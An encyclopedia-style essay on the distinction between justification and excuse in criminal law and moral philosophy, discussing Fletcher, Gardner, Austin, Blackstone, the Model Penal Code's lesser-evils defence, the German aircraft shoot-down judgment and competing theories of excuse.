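# Justification and excuse in criminal law and moral philosophy

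## Was it wrong, was it justified, is the agent excused?

Justification and excuse are two different answers to an accusation. A justified act is permissible although it harms someone. A woman who breaks a man's arm to stop him from strangling her has done nothing wrong. An excused act is wrong, but the person who did it is not fully to blame. A shopkeeper who sells a banned pesticide after the licensing office wrongly told her it was legal has done something wrong, but the office's error excuses her. In a criminal trial both answers normally lead to acquittal, and for a long time English and American lawyers saw little reason to distinguish them. Theorists who distinguish them think the difference matters a good deal beyond the verdict, including for who may resist the act, who must pay for the harm and what the public may condemn.

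The American legal scholar George Fletcher, in his encyclopedia article *Justification*, arranges the matter as three questions, which a court should take in order:

1. Did the act violate a valid norm of the criminal law?
2. Was the violation unlawful, that is, unjustified?
3. Is the person accountable for the unlawful act, that is, unexcused?

A "no" at any point ends the inquiry, and only three answers of "yes" add up to criminal liability.

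Someone who kills a fly violates no norm of the criminal law, so the inquiry stops at the first question and he needs no good reason for what he did. Killing a human attacker does violate the norm against homicide. To justify it, the defender has to point to the attack and to the fact that the force was necessary and reasonable. If she can, the killing is lawful and the inquiry stops at the second question. An insane man who assaults a passer-by has also violated a norm, and nothing about the situation justified the assault. He escapes liability only at the third question, because his condition prevents anyone from holding him responsible.

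### What counts as an offence

Killing a fly and killing an attacker differ in more than the wording of the homicide statute. As Fletcher notes, a killing in self-defence leaves regret that a human being has died, and nobody need feel this about the fly. In *Fletcher on Offences and Defences*, the British legal philosopher John Gardner (2004) thinks Fletcher never quite explained what separates the question of whether an act was wrong from the question of whether it was justified, and he borrows an explanation from the theorist Kenneth Campbell. On this account, an offence is an act of a kind that there is real reason not to do. A justification cites reasons for the act that the reasons against it do not defeat. The reasons against it remain, which is why even a justified act can leave something to regret.

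Consent is a good test of the idea. Nobody has a general reason to avoid sexual intercourse, so the absence of consent belongs in the definition of rape, and a man whose partner consented has no offence to justify. There is a general reason not to injure people, even willing people, so English law treats consent to an injury as a defence, where it helps the accused at all. But in *Brown*, a prosecution of men who had taken part in consensual sado-masochism, two of the House of Lords judges thought there was no offence in the first place unless consent was absent. They disagreed with their colleagues about whether a consensual injury is bad at all, which no method of classification could have settled.

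Some offences include fault in their definition, which blurs the line between asking whether an act was wrong and asking whether it was justified. Gardner's example is a parent who takes children mountaineering. The parent has a weighty reason not to do it, but a duty only not to do it recklessly or negligently. A parent who had good enough reasons for running the risk will say "I was not reckless". This denies the reckless wrong by justifying something else, the exposure of the children to danger. Gardner concludes that wrongs of this sort depend on simpler ones whose definitions don't mention fault.

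### Denials, defences and immunities

Lawyers use the word "defence" for nearly anything that lets an accused person avoid conviction, and this hides several distinctions. Robinson (1982), in *Criminal Law Defenses*, sorted defences into five groups, aiming to give them the systematic order that modern criminal codes already gave offences. In a failure of proof defence, the accused denies an element of the crime, for example by claiming that he was elsewhere or did not intend the result. Offence modifications cover conduct that fits the wording of a prohibition but does not involve the evil it is meant to prevent. A parent who pays a ransom literally assists the kidnapper, but prosecutors do not treat such parents as accomplices. Justifications and excuses are the third and fourth groups. The fifth consists of non-exculpatory defences, which block a conviction for reasons unrelated to whether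 the accused deserved one.

Diplomatic immunity and the rule against trying someone for an offence of which another court has acquitted him are the standard examples of non-exculpatory defences. A diplomat who punches a waiter and then claims immunity has not explained why he did it. He may have acted in self-defence or out of bad temper, but the court will not find out because it cannot try him. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, observes that justifications and excuses resemble each other far more than either resembles such an immunity, since both clear the accused. She adds that people have had trouble agreeing on how the two differ in the way they clear him.

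Infancy and insanity are harder to classify. Fletcher, in a companion article, *Excuse*, calls insanity the paradigm of an excuse. Gardner denies that it is an excuse. On his view, we excuse someone when we assess the reasons on which that person acted and find them good enough to remove the blame. A small child or a person in a psychotic state may be unable to offer reasons that anyone could assess, so the plea concerns the capacity to answer for oneself. Such a plea can be called an "exemption". The dispute does not affect Fletcher's three questions, because on both views the insane man's assault remains an unjustified wrong, but it does affect what the accused is claiming about himself. The shopkeeper with the bad advice asks to be judged by ordinary standards and expects to meet them, whereas the insane man's lawyer argues that those standards do not apply to him.

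| Plea | Was there an offence? | Was the act permissible? | Is the agent fully to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial (alibi, lack of intent) | No | Needs no answer | Needs no answer |
| Justification (self-defence) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Excuse (reliance on wrong official advice) | Yes | No | No |
| Exemption (infancy, insanity) | Yes | No | No, for want of capacity |
| Immunity (diplomatic status, earlier acquittal) | Left open | Left open | Left open |

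Husak (1992), in *Serial View of Criminal Law Defenses*, rejects the fixed order of the questions, arguing that a definition of one type of defence should not specify how that type relates to the others. If an excuse is by definition a defence for unjustified acts, a jury has to decide that the accused acted without justification before it can excuse her. Yet jurors might be sure that she was not to blame and still disagree about whether she acted rightly. The objection seems fair as a point about how courts should proceed. It is weaker as an objection to the idea that "was it right?" and "is she to blame?" are separate questions, and if anything it relies on that idea.

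### The same contrast in ordinary speech

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) drew the distinction from the way people respond to everyday accusations. When we justify an action, he wrote, "we accept responsibility but deny that it was bad", whereas when we excuse it, we admit that it was bad but do not accept full responsibility, or any. His example in *A Plea for Excuses* is a dropped tea-tray. The person who dropped it offers a justification if he says the crash prevented an emotional storm that was about to break out, and an excuse if he says there was a wasp.

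Austin traced part of the confusion to the word "blame". Someone who blames a guest for breaking a vase may mainly mean that he disapproves of the breaking, and then the right reply is a justification. Or he may take it for granted that the breaking was bad and mean that the guest is responsible for it, and then the right reply is an excuse. Some pleas can be meant as either. A man who says he was provoked may mean that rage overcame him and he was not fully himself, or that after such an injury he was entitled to hit back.

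Austin qualified his formula in two ways. He thought that few excuses clear a person completely. Someone who has broken a dish, for example, may be able to plead only clumsiness, which is itself a fault. He also conceded that "responsibility" is not always the right word, since a person can plead that she had no real choice and still accept responsibility for what she did. The formula is therefore a good way to begin sorting pleas, but it is not a definition. Austin's category of excuses is also wider than the law's because it includes accidents and slips. A modern criminal court would usually treat these as denials of intent or negligence, although English courts did not always do so.

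### How two pleas came to share one verdict

William Blackstone's eighteenth-century *Commentaries*, for generations the standard account of English law, divided homicide into three kinds: justifiable, excusable and felonious. An officer who carried out a lawful death sentence committed justifiable homicide, as did a householder who killed a robber in the act, and Blackstone wrote that such a killer deserved "commendation rather than blame". Excusable homicide took two forms. One was misadventure, as when the head of a workman's hatchet flies off and kills a bystander. The other was *se defendendo*, killing in self-defence during a sudden brawl after retreating as far as was safe. *Se defendendo* also covered a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank that cannot hold them both.

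According to Blackstone, lawyers presumed that both the workman and the man with his back to the wall were partly at fault. They supposed that the workman had been careless. In a quarrel, both parties were usually somewhat to blame, and a court could hardly establish who had started it. Blackstone also suggested that the presumption would make people slower to kill on their own judgment, because nobody who killed without the law's express warrant would be held wholly free of guilt.

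The formal penalty for excusable homicide was forfeiture of the killer's goods, which Fletcher puts at the centre of the historical contrast between excuse and justification. A man who pleaded *se defendendo* escaped execution but lost his property, while a man covered by a 1532 statute on killing robbers, murderers and night-time housebreakers kept his property and went free. That was the rule, but by the middle of the eighteenth century the two pleas often differed in practice only by a fee, and sometimes not at all. Blackstone reports that, as far back as the records went, the excused killer had received a pardon and the return of his goods as a matter of right, paying only for the paperwork. Where the facts were plain, judges usually spared him even this by allowing a general verdict of acquittal.

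Legislators later removed the remaining penalties. A Virginia statute of the 1790s acquitted anyone who killed by misfortune or in self-defence. In England, section 7 of the *Offences Against the Person Act 1861* ruled out any punishment or forfeiture for such killings, though its heading was still "Excusable Homicide". Meanwhile, according to Fletcher, the statutory justification of self-defence replaced the old excuse of *se defendendo*, and the excuse of misadventure became a denial that the killing was intentional or negligent. The hatchet man would now deny that he had committed a crime, rather than confess to a wrong and ask for indulgence.

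### Why theorists took the distinction up again

With the penalty gone, lawyers could treat the distinction between justification and excuse as purely academic. Fletcher's *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978) was the most ambitious attempt to show that they were mistaken. In *Rethinking Criminal Law Excuses* (1980), a review of the book, the philosopher Herbert Fingarette describes the habit Fletcher was attacking. Common lawyers had come to treat an excuse as another way of denying that the accused had committed the crime, typically by denying that he had the required knowledge or intention.

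Fingarette thought that this produced bad law. Insane offenders often know what they are doing, know that it is a crime, and plan it at length. To acquit them under the common-law approach, a court has to pretend that they did not "really" know or did not "really" act voluntarily, which he called at best a "benevolent fiction". In his view, they are excused because their intention grew out of madness, and a court can say so openly only if it treats the excuse as a separate question.

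Fletcher argued that criminal law contains two kinds of norm. Some are for the public and set out what people may do. Others are for judges and juries and set out when to hold a person accountable for breaking a norm of the first kind. Justifications belong with the norms for the public, since a person can sensibly reason that she may use force because someone is attacking her. Excuses belong with the norms for judges and juries, since nobody could decide what to do by reasoning, "I may kill, because I do not realise that I am killing." Fletcher also points out that a court may excuse a woman because she did not know of a law, but if she leaves the courthouse and breaks it again, she is guilty.

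Fingarette found this argument forceful, but he criticized Fletcher's use of the word "wrongful", which sometimes meant only that an act broke a legal norm and sometimes that it was a moral wrong deserving punishment. Fletcher himself admitted that many possession offences are morally neutral, and it is hard to see what moral blame an excuse would lift from someone who has merely committed one. The criticism applies mainly to Fletcher's claim that all punishment rests on moral desert. Defining an offence as an act that there is real reason not to do avoids the ambiguity, but some breaches of statute will then not count as offences, unless a legislature's prohibition is in itself a reason not to do what it prohibits.

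The distinction between justification and excuse had practical consequences in cases of prison escape. From 1974 a number of American courts, most influentially a Californian court in *People v. Lovercamp*, allowed a defence to prisoners who had fled from threatened violence, without making clear whether the escape was justified or only excused. The prisoner would be acquitted either way, but the distinction determined whether a guard who knew why she was running had any right to stop her.

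## What justifies a harmful act

On the simplest theory of justification, people may do what the criminal law forbids if this prevents more harm than it causes. Lawyers call this justification "choice of evils" or "lesser evils". A prisoner who escapes because she has been threatened with a beating, for example, breaks the law to avoid something worse. Fletcher's example in *Justification* is a person who takes a neighbour's car without permission because it is the fastest way to get a sick child to hospital.

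The best-known statutory version of the necessity defence is section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which influenced thirty-four revisions of state criminal codes between 1962 and 1983. The actor must believe that the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm to himself or someone else. That harm must be greater than the harm the offence exists to prevent. The defence fails if the legislature has already settled the conflict, either by a specific rule for the situation or by a plain intention to exclude the defence. If recklessness or negligence is enough for the offence charged, the defence also fails for an actor who was reckless or negligent in creating the emergency or in judging the need to act.

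The actor's belief is relevant to whether the act was necessary. But according to Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the judge or jury, not the actor, decides which harm was greater. A man who burns down a hotel because he sincerely believes its ugliness is a greater harm than its destruction has no defence.

The *Model Penal Code* does not require the danger to be imminent. The *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes copies the Code's test almost word for word but adds that requirement, and *Justification* gives a reason for adding it. Someone might think that the Alaska pipeline threatens more harm to the environment than destroying it would cause. Without an imminence requirement, he could blow it up and claim that he chose the lesser evil, even though the legislature should decide whether Alaska has a pipeline.

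### The engineer and the sluice

Suppose a storm has overfilled a reservoir, and an engineer estimates a 60% chance that the dam will fail. If it fails, ten people in the valley will die. She can remove the danger by opening a sluice, but the water would run through a gorge where a man is camping. She cannot reach him, and he would face a 5% risk of drowning. Exposing someone to such a risk is ordinarily a crime.

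The expected number of deaths is the probability of the accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

- Sluice closed: 0.60 × 10 = 6
- Sluice open: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

The danger she removes is 120 times as large as the one she creates. Section 3.02 requires only that the harm avoided be greater than the harm caused, so she easily meets this requirement. But if she had negligently let the reservoir overfill, she could not use the defence against a charge of negligent homicide.

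Now suppose that the camper drowns. There was a 40% chance that the dam would have held with the sluice closed. If the two risks were independent, opening the sluice carried a 2% chance (0.05 × 0.40) of killing someone unnecessarily. Because she opened it, nobody will ever know whether the camper's death was unnecessary.

Her act is still justified. The test in Section 3.02 is based on the harm she was trying to avoid, and even if a court counts the camper's death as a certainty, six expected deaths outweigh one. Justifications are also supposed to let people know what they may do, and people have to decide before they know how things will turn out. A rule that justified the engineer only if the camper lived could not guide her decision at the sluice.

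Kent Greenawalt, an American legal scholar, reaches a similar result in a harder case. *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions* (Schopp, 1993) describes the case, in which a forest ranger burns a stretch of forest as a firebreak, reasonably but wrongly believing that he must do so to save a town. Greenawalt thinks the ranger is justified because he made the best choice anyone could have expected of him. Fletcher would only excuse him. The engineer does not need Greenawalt's argument, because she made no mistake. She correctly judged the risk to be 5%, and risks of that size sometimes lead to harm.

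The camper's death does make some difference. Gardner points out in *Justifications and Reasons* that a reason to succeed at something is distinct from a reason to try. A man who cannot swim has no reason to try to rescue someone from a stormy sea, but he does have a reason to rescue them, which is why he is horrified that he can't. The engineer had a reason not to kill the camper as well as a reason to try not to, so his death counts against what she did in a way that a narrow escape would not have.

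### Where weighing stops

If only the total mattered, the engineer could open the sluice even if this were certain to kill the camper, since one death is still fewer than six. Many people will hesitate to accept that. In other cases, the law or most people's moral judgment is plainly not based on the total.

Self-defence often justifies acts that weighing the harms would not. Section 3.04 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* would allow a person to kill an attacker to prevent kidnapping, rape or serious bodily injury, which are usually thought to be lesser harms than death. The section also sets no limit on how many attackers a person may kill, so a woman may kill all three men who are trying to murder her if she has to.

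Fletcher tries to explain this in *Justification* by saying that we discount an attacker's interests because he is a culpable wrongdoer. If the discount is large enough, even a modest interest of the defender outweighs the attacker's life. But Fletcher concedes that wrongdoing and culpability are not themselves interests that can be weighed. An example of Schopp's also shows that culpability cannot be the whole explanation. A police officer enters a house after reports of gunfire and finds that a six-year-old has shot his sister, apparently thinking it was a game. The boy laughs, points the gun at the officer and begins to pull the trigger. The officer may shoot him, although the boy is not culpable and shooting him saves at best one life at the loss of another. It seems more natural to say that the officer has a right not to be killed, which he keeps even when the number of lives on each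 side is equal.

Rights can also forbid what weighing harms would allow. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and distributing his organs. Read literally, the central test in section 3.02 would favour the surgeon, because five deaths are worse than one, but hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may kill the visitor. One difference from the sluice case is that the surgeon's plan depends on the visitor, while the engineer's plan would have worked just as well if the camper had not been there.

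Some theorists think that saving enough lives can override even this kind of objection. Joshua Dressler, one of Fletcher's main critics, imagines someone who can save a thousand innocent children only by killing one innocent person. He thinks one could plausibly say that the killing is justified and that the victim would also be justified in fighting back. The example does not show at what number between five and a thousand the killing would become justified, or why.

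Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft, as a last resort, if someone was about to use it as a weapon against human lives. In a commentary on the court case about the Act, Lepsius describes the question as whether the state may weigh the lives of those in the plane against the lives of those on the ground. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) held that the state may not, because killing innocent passengers and crew to save others would treat those killed as mere objects and deny the value that every person has.

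The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected several arguments against this conclusion. One was that anyone who boards a plane consents to being shot down if hijackers take it over, which the court called an "entirely preposterous fiction". A more serious argument was that the passengers were "doomed anyway", so shooting down the plane would shorten their lives by only minutes. The court answered that a life has the same protection however long it will last. It added that people on the ground, deciding within minutes and on poor information, could rarely be sure that the passengers were doomed. The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect the people in the target area, but held that it may use only constitutional means to do so.

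Hijackers alone on a plane were a different matter. They had created the danger and could end it at any time by turning away or landing, so holding them to the consequences of their choice respected them as responsible agents. (The judges still struck down the whole provision, because the federal legislature had no power to enact it.)

Shooting down the plane may not use the passengers as a means, since it would work just as well with only the hijackers on board. In that respect the passengers resemble the camper more than the surgeon's victim. The case differs more clearly from the sluice because the state would deliberately fire on people it was almost certain to kill. The judgment is more lenient about smaller risks. Wreckage from a plane carrying only hijackers might kill people below, but the judges treated this as a risk to consider in each case and did not think it invalidated the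 power to shoot by itself. A comparison of expected deaths can therefore justify exposing a bystander to a small risk even if it could not justify killing him.

The German Federal Constitutional Court decided that a legislature may not declare such a killing lawful in advance. It expressly left open how the criminal law should judge someone who ordered one anyway, so an excuse remains possible.

### What a justification leaves behind

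Two killings that Campbell describes, and Gardner quotes, illustrate Campbell's point that the reasons against a justified act remain. In the first, someone shoots a terrorist who is about to detonate a bomb that will kill dozens of people. The shooting is probably more than merely permissible. But as long as the law treats the terrorist's life as having value, it recognises a reason against killing him, even though the reason for saving the others overrides it. In the second, someone kills an outlaw in a society whose law does not protect outlaws. This killer needs no defence, because that society's law never recognised a reason to spare the victim.

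Gardner calls Campbell's point the "remainders thesis" and explains it by distinguishing a defeated reason from a cancelled one. If a friend releases me from a promise to meet her for lunch, my reason to go is cancelled. If I miss the lunch to take an injured stranger to hospital, my reason to go is defeated but remains, and I ought to ring her.

Regret may be weak evidence that a reason against the harm survives, since people also regret deaths by lightning, which nobody had a reason not to send. But the surviving reason also affects what the agent should do. The engineer should open the sluice no further than she has to, and she should send a boat after the camper. It is hard to see why she should do either if the danger to the valley had cancelled her reason not to endanger him. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* leaves room for the law to recognize this surviving reason,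 since section 3.01 preserves any civil remedy for justified conduct, though whether the engineer should pay is a further question.

### Cancelling permissions

Outside the law, a person can usually cite any good reason for what she did, but a criminal court will consider only a few. Gardner explains this using an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

Raz thinks that a mandatory rule gives people a reason to act in a certain way and also a reason not to act on some of the considerations against doing so. He calls a reason not to act on other reasons "exclusionary". A promise, for example, is a reason to do what one promised, and it also excludes the fact that breaking it would be easy and convenient. A person who keeps her promise need not show that it outweighed the inconvenience, because she was not supposed to weigh the inconvenience.

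According to Gardner, such rules are useful because people who act directly on the underlying reasons often get them wrong, or let one reason distort their view of the others. A rule will sometimes produce the wrong result in a particular case, but he considers this a minor drawback compared with the many more mistakes it prevents.

On this view, the criminal law purports to exclude every reason for committing an offence. If flooding the gorge were prohibited and there were no defence, the ten lives in the valley would be irrelevant in court. A justificatory defence lifts the exclusion for certain reasons, and Gardner calls it a "cancelling permission". It cancels only the bar on acting for those reasons, so the reason against the act remains. The danger to the valley is then weighed against the danger to the camper in the ordinary way. Gardner also infers that only someone who acts for one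 of the readmitted reasons can use the defence, which Robinson disputes.

The account can also be applied to the surgeon. His five patients' need for organs matters a great deal, but the law has not readmitted it as a reason for killing, so it can't be weighed in favor of killing. This describes the limit on weighing but doesn't explain it, and we still need a theory of rights to show why some reasons should stay excluded.

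Gardner uses the account to test two rival descriptions of justification. Fletcher sometimes called justified acts "exceptions" to a prohibition and spoke of "nominal" violations. When a true exception applies, no offence is committed. Murder at common law, for example, requires a killing under "the Queen's peace", so a soldier who kills an enemy combatant in war has not committed murder and needs no defence. If self-defence were an exception like this, the defender would have no more to regret, as far as the law was concerned, than if she had killed a fly. Fletcher rejected that conclusion. Gardner suggests that Fletcher was half right, because the rule loses its mandatory force when a justification applies, but the ordinary reason behind the rule survives.

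Robinson's early description is less convincing. In a 1975 article he wrote that justified behaviour is "not only tolerated but encouraged". Gardner objects that this assumes a justification cancels the reasons against an act, leaving nothing to regret. He also points out that Robinson himself wrote in a 1982 article that justified conduct causes a real harm, which the law tolerates only to avoid a greater one. But Gardner's objection goes slightly too far, because encouragement and regret are compatible. A town can encourage its engineers to open sluices in an emergency and still mourn the campers who die as a result. A better objection is that many justified acts are ones nobody would want to encourage, such as killing a burglar when one could have safely left by the back door.

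### Who decides?

Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, argues that Fletcher, Robinson and Gardner all concentrate on the merits of the act and neglect who had the authority to decide on it. A prison officer who gives a convict the punishment that a court would later have imposed is a vigilante. Police who search a house without a warrant generally act without justification, even if a judge would have granted one. Thorburn concludes that a justification always depends on an authoritative decision by the right person. In emergencies, that person may be an ordinary citizen acting temporarily as a kind of public official.

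Thorburn's view would change what a court does in the engineer's case. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the judge or jury decides for itself whether the harm she avoided was greater. Thorburn would have the court ask whether the decision was hers to make and whether she reached it properly, and defer to it if so. The examples of the prison officer and the police are convincing, but they may not need a new theory, because a cancelling permission can be limited to people in a certain role, just as it can be limited to certain reasons. Self-defence is harder to fit into Thorburn's theory, since a woman fighting off a strangler does not seem to be exercising a public power.

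### Right, or only tolerable?

Everyone in this debate agrees that a justified act is at least permissible. Fletcher holds that it is also right. According to Schopp, Fletcher argues that the criminal law should guide people by giving a correct answer for each situation, and that a person who acts on that answer has a right to do so and others have no right to interfere. He also argues that if justified acts were merely permissible, two people could be justified in fighting each other, and the law would have failed to prevent violence.

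Dressler and Greenawalt reply that the criminal law sets a minimum standard, which leaves people considerable room to prefer their own interests to those of others. Under the American Law Institute's section on self-defence, for example, a person must generally retreat before using deadly force if she knows she can retreat in complete safety, but she usually need not retreat from her own home. A householder who could slip out and call the police may therefore stay and kill an intruder who threatens her life. The law justifies her even though it would be better if she left.

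Schopp distinguishes three senses in which justified acts might be called "right": morally best, obligatory and not wrongful. A justified act is not always morally best, because the officer who risks his own life rather than shoot the six-year-old does something heroic. Nor is it always obligatory. A passer-by who could lawfully tackle a purse-snatcher, but steps aside for fear of being hurt, normally breaches no duty. Justified acts are right in the sense of "not wrongful", but this adds nothing to the claim that they are permissible. Schopp argues that the form of the law supports this view. A prohibition with a defence attached amounts to "you may not do this, except in these circumstances", and the exception merely permits the act in those circumstances.

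Mitchell Berman, whom Thorburn cites, describes an old, deranged and disabled intruder whom the householder could easily avoid. The law may justify using force against the intruder, but Berman thinks it would be morally impermissible. If he is right, a legal justification does not guarantee that an act is even morally permissible.

Fletcher's view is most attractive in cases like the sluice, where the reasons are so one-sided that an engineer in charge of the dam would do wrong to leave the sluice closed. But her act is obligatory because of the size of the danger and the job she holds, and justification alone would not make it so. Gardner's account allows for this, since it requires only that the agent act for an undefeated reason. Gardner notes that opposing reasons are sometimes incomparable, so that neither defeats the other. Someone in that position is justified whichever way she acts,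 so the act she chooses cannot have been the only right one.

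## What excuses a wrongdoer

A person who had no adequate reason for what she did may still escape blame. The shopkeeper who sold the banned pesticide is one example, and a man who strikes too soon because he is terrified of an attack may be another. Theorists disagree about what such people have in common. The answer affects which excuses the law should accept and how much it should demand of anyone who pleads one.

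Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, based excuses on the purpose of punishment. Punishment hurts, so on his view the state should inflict it only where it deters crime. Threats don't deter the insane, so punishing them causes pain for nothing, and the law should excuse them.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this argument a "spectacular nonsequitur". At most, Bentham had shown that the threat of punishment has no effect on insane people. Punishing them might still affect everyone else. A sane man planning a murder might hope to fake insanity if caught, and punishing the insane as well would remove that hope. As Fletcher points out in *Excuse*, people have also used deterrence to argue for ignoring excuses. If courts convict those who broke the law through fear or ignorance, others may resist fear more firmly and take more trouble to learn the law. Bentham's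 theory makes the insane man's excuse depend on the sum of these effects, and most people are far surer that punishing him would be wrong than they could be of any such sum.

### A fair opportunity to obey

Hart's own theory holds that punishing someone is fair only if he had the normal capacity to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use it. Sendor (1996), in *The Relevance of Conduct and Character to Guilt and Punishment*, sorts American excuses in much the same way. Insanity excuses people who lacked the capacity to obey, while duress and mistakes of fact excuse people who had it but whose circumstances, through no fault of theirs, denied them a fair opportunity. Hart thought that excuses also protect freedom, because people can plan their lives to avoid punishment only if the law spares those who could not have complied. The philosopher David Brink has since built a general theory of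 responsibility on fair opportunity, and Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, examines what Brink's theory implies for insanity and diminished capacity.

Fletcher's version concentrates on pressure. In *Excuse*, he argues that an excused act is one the agent could not have avoided, so that it is attributable more to the pressure than to her. He means that no one could fairly have expected her to resist, not that she was literally unable to, which is why people call his theory one of "normative" involuntariness. A witness who lies in court to escape a severe beating will probably have an excuse, but a man who maims several people to escape a few bruises will not, even if he was just as frightened. A woman on hunger strike who steals food cannot plead starvation, because she is responsible for the pressure she was under.

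The view that wrongdoers are excused when they are overwhelmed works well for threats and some kinds of mental illness, but it has trouble with ignorance of the law. Los Angeles once required convicted felons to register with the police within five days of arriving in the city. Lambert, a convicted felon who had never heard of the rule, did not register. In 1957 the United States Supreme Court held that her conviction for this was unconstitutional because the city had not given her enough notice of the duty. Fletcher says her conduct was involuntary in the sense that she did not choose to do wrong. That seems a good reason to acquit her, but it has little to do with being overwhelmed, since nobody had put her under any pressure.

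Appeals to fairness may also fail to explain why people are excused. In *Reply to Critics*, Gardner (2007) makes this objection to William Wilson, who had argued that some excuses rest simply on the unfairness of expecting people to obey. It is unfair to expect obedience to a law nobody has announced, or to expect it of a sleepwalker or someone who was justified in breaking the law. It is also unfair to expect it of someone with an excuse, but Gardner thinks this is because she has the excuse, so the unfairness can't be what gives her one. Hart and Fletcher could reply that they trace the unfairness to a missing capacity, severe pressure or a lack of warning. But then these conditions are what excuse people, and we still don't know why they belong together.

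### Bad character and ill will

Other theories begin with what an act shows about the person who did it. David Hume wrote that actions are "temporary and perishing", and that they bring a person neither honour nor infamy unless they come from something lasting in his character. On what is now called the "Humean" view (scholars doubt whether Hume held it), an excuse shows that a wrongful act was out of character. Sendor describes three versions, taken from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. In the first, an act counts against someone because it expresses a settled disposition to break the law. In the second, it counts because such a disposition caused it, and in the third, it counts only if both are true.

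The best case for the character theory is a peaceful, law-abiding woman who attacks someone during a single episode of temporary insanity. Her act is poor evidence of what she is normally like. But a man with a chronic mental illness may attack people regularly, and his lawyer will rely on that pattern to prove the illness. Sendor explains that character theorists can answer that the man's character is dangerous but not bad, since a bad character requires the capacity to resist one's inclinations. This seems to concede a good deal to Hart. The theory also excuses too many people. An accountant who embezzles a client's savings after thirty years of honesty has acted out of character, but she has no excuse.

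The British philosopher P. F. Strawson proposed a test that does not depend on a person's record. In his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way. We resent the ill will or indifference people show in their actions, and an excuse shows that there was none. R. Jay Wallace developed the idea in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), arguing that moral obligations govern our choices, so a person who causes harm by accident or in ignorance has not violated one. This explains why she is blameless, but it makes her excuse look like a denial that she did wrong.

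Westen (2004), in *An Attitudinal Theory of Excuse*, adapts the approach to criminal law and avoids that result. On his account, someone who does what a statute prohibits is blameless if she acted out of proper respect for the interests the statute protects. The shopkeeper fits this well because, although she sold a dangerous product, she asked the licensing office first, as someone who cared about her customers' safety would.

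Well-meaning offenders are harder for theories of this kind. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond imagines an official who leaks state secrets because he wrongly believes that the public will benefit. Matravers (2025) discusses this example in *Nuance and Morality in the Criminal Law*. The official does not seem to lack concern for others, but few courts would excuse him. Matravers adds a leaker who sincerely believes that everyone, including the people his country would expel, is better off in an ethnically uniform nation. Matravers finds the belief abhorrent but is inclined to think the man less to blame morally, though no less guilty in law. A defender of the theory could say that proper respect for people includes taking care to find out what is good for them. That is probably right, but it means that meaning well is not enough, and we need some standard for how well people should think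 and act.

Simester (2021), in *Fundamentals of Criminal Law*, comes closer to such a standard. On Matravers's account of the theory, a wrongdoer is culpable when she engages badly with the reasons against her act, in a way that reflects a moral vice. She may prefer bad reasons to good ones, like a man who stabs an opponent when he could walk away. Or she may fail to notice a reason she should have noticed, like a mother on the beach who never thinks to check on her children in the water before they drift out and drown. The mother did not choose to let them die, but her failure to think of the risk reflects badly on her character.

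On Simester's theory, the vice need only appear on the occasion in question, so the honest accountant has no excuse. Lamond objects that "vice" suggests a settled trait and prefers "moral failing". Matravers mostly agrees, and worries that the word "vice" encourages law-abiding people to think of offenders as a different and worse kind of person.

### The soldier at the checkpoint

Gardner's theory also concerns how well someone responded to reasons, but it makes the standard depend on the person's role. The central example of Gardner, in *The Gist of Excuses*, is a young, inexperienced soldier at a checkpoint in a troubled frontier zone. The intelligence services have warned him to expect a terrorist attack that day. A motorist reaches for her car documents. The soldier thinks she is going for a gun, panics and kills her with a single shot. Gardner assumes that the killing was wrongful and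 asks what could excuse it. (Whether a reasonable mistake of this kind excuses or justifies is itself disputed.)

On the Humean view, we should find out whether the soldier usually panics. Gardner thinks this misunderstands how acts are related to character. Cowards are people who tend to act in cowardly ways, so a cowardly act is part of what makes someone a coward, not just evidence of a hidden condition. Even a first cowardly act therefore shows its agent in a cowardly light. To be excused, the agent has to show that the act, though wrong, was not cowardly. He can't admit that it was cowardly and deny that this reflects on him. Likewise, the soldier must show that he was not too quick to panic.

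According to Gardner, people with excuses have lived up to our expectations, by which he means what we are entitled to demand of them, not what we predict they will do. A spiteful man who does something spiteful has done what we predicted, but that doesn't excuse him. A soldier meets Gardner's standard if he keeps his head as well as someone in his position should.

What we may demand of people depends on their role. A soldier should be more level-headed than most people, because coping with threats is his job. A sergeant should be more level-headed than a new recruit, because learning to be a soldier partly means learning not to panic. We judge a man who betrays a friend under threat by the loyalty that friendship requires, and a climber who cuts his partner's rope by the dependability that climbers owe each other. Gardner gives no verdict on the soldier, but under the theory his lawyer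 would have to argue that the warning and the motorist's movement gave the soldier good grounds for thinking she was armed, and that his fear was no greater than a recruit with his training should have felt.

Jeremy Horder, who wrote a book on excuses, *Excusing Crime* (2004), objects that anyone who needs an excuse has already done wrong and so failed in his role, which makes it seem odd to keep judging him by that role's standards. Gardner answers that a role has standards of fitness as well as standards of success. A thorough doctor who misdiagnoses a patient has failed as a doctor but is not thereby unfit to be one. The soldier has failed, because soldiers should not kill innocent motorists, but his excuse depends on whether the killing also shows that he was unfit for checkpoint duty.

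Some people who kill have no relevant role. A woman who kills her violent husband, for example, can't be judged by the standards of a good victim, because nobody should be a victim of domestic violence and no such standards exist. Gardner says that the law should then judge her simply as a human being. He admits that philosophers have never agreed on what this requires, but he thinks the law can settle on one of several defensible standards, so that everyone knows how much courage and self-control to expect of other people. This is reasonable, but in the most serious cases the theory leaves judges and juries to fill in much of the standard.

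### Could he have done better?

A more obvious defence for the soldier is that he was as level-headed as he was capable of being. Many people think that excuses should depend in this way on a person's own capacities. The view is sometimes called "Kantian", although Gardner quotes a passage in which Kant rejects it. Hart's theory is similar, since it makes excuses depend on what the accused was able to do.

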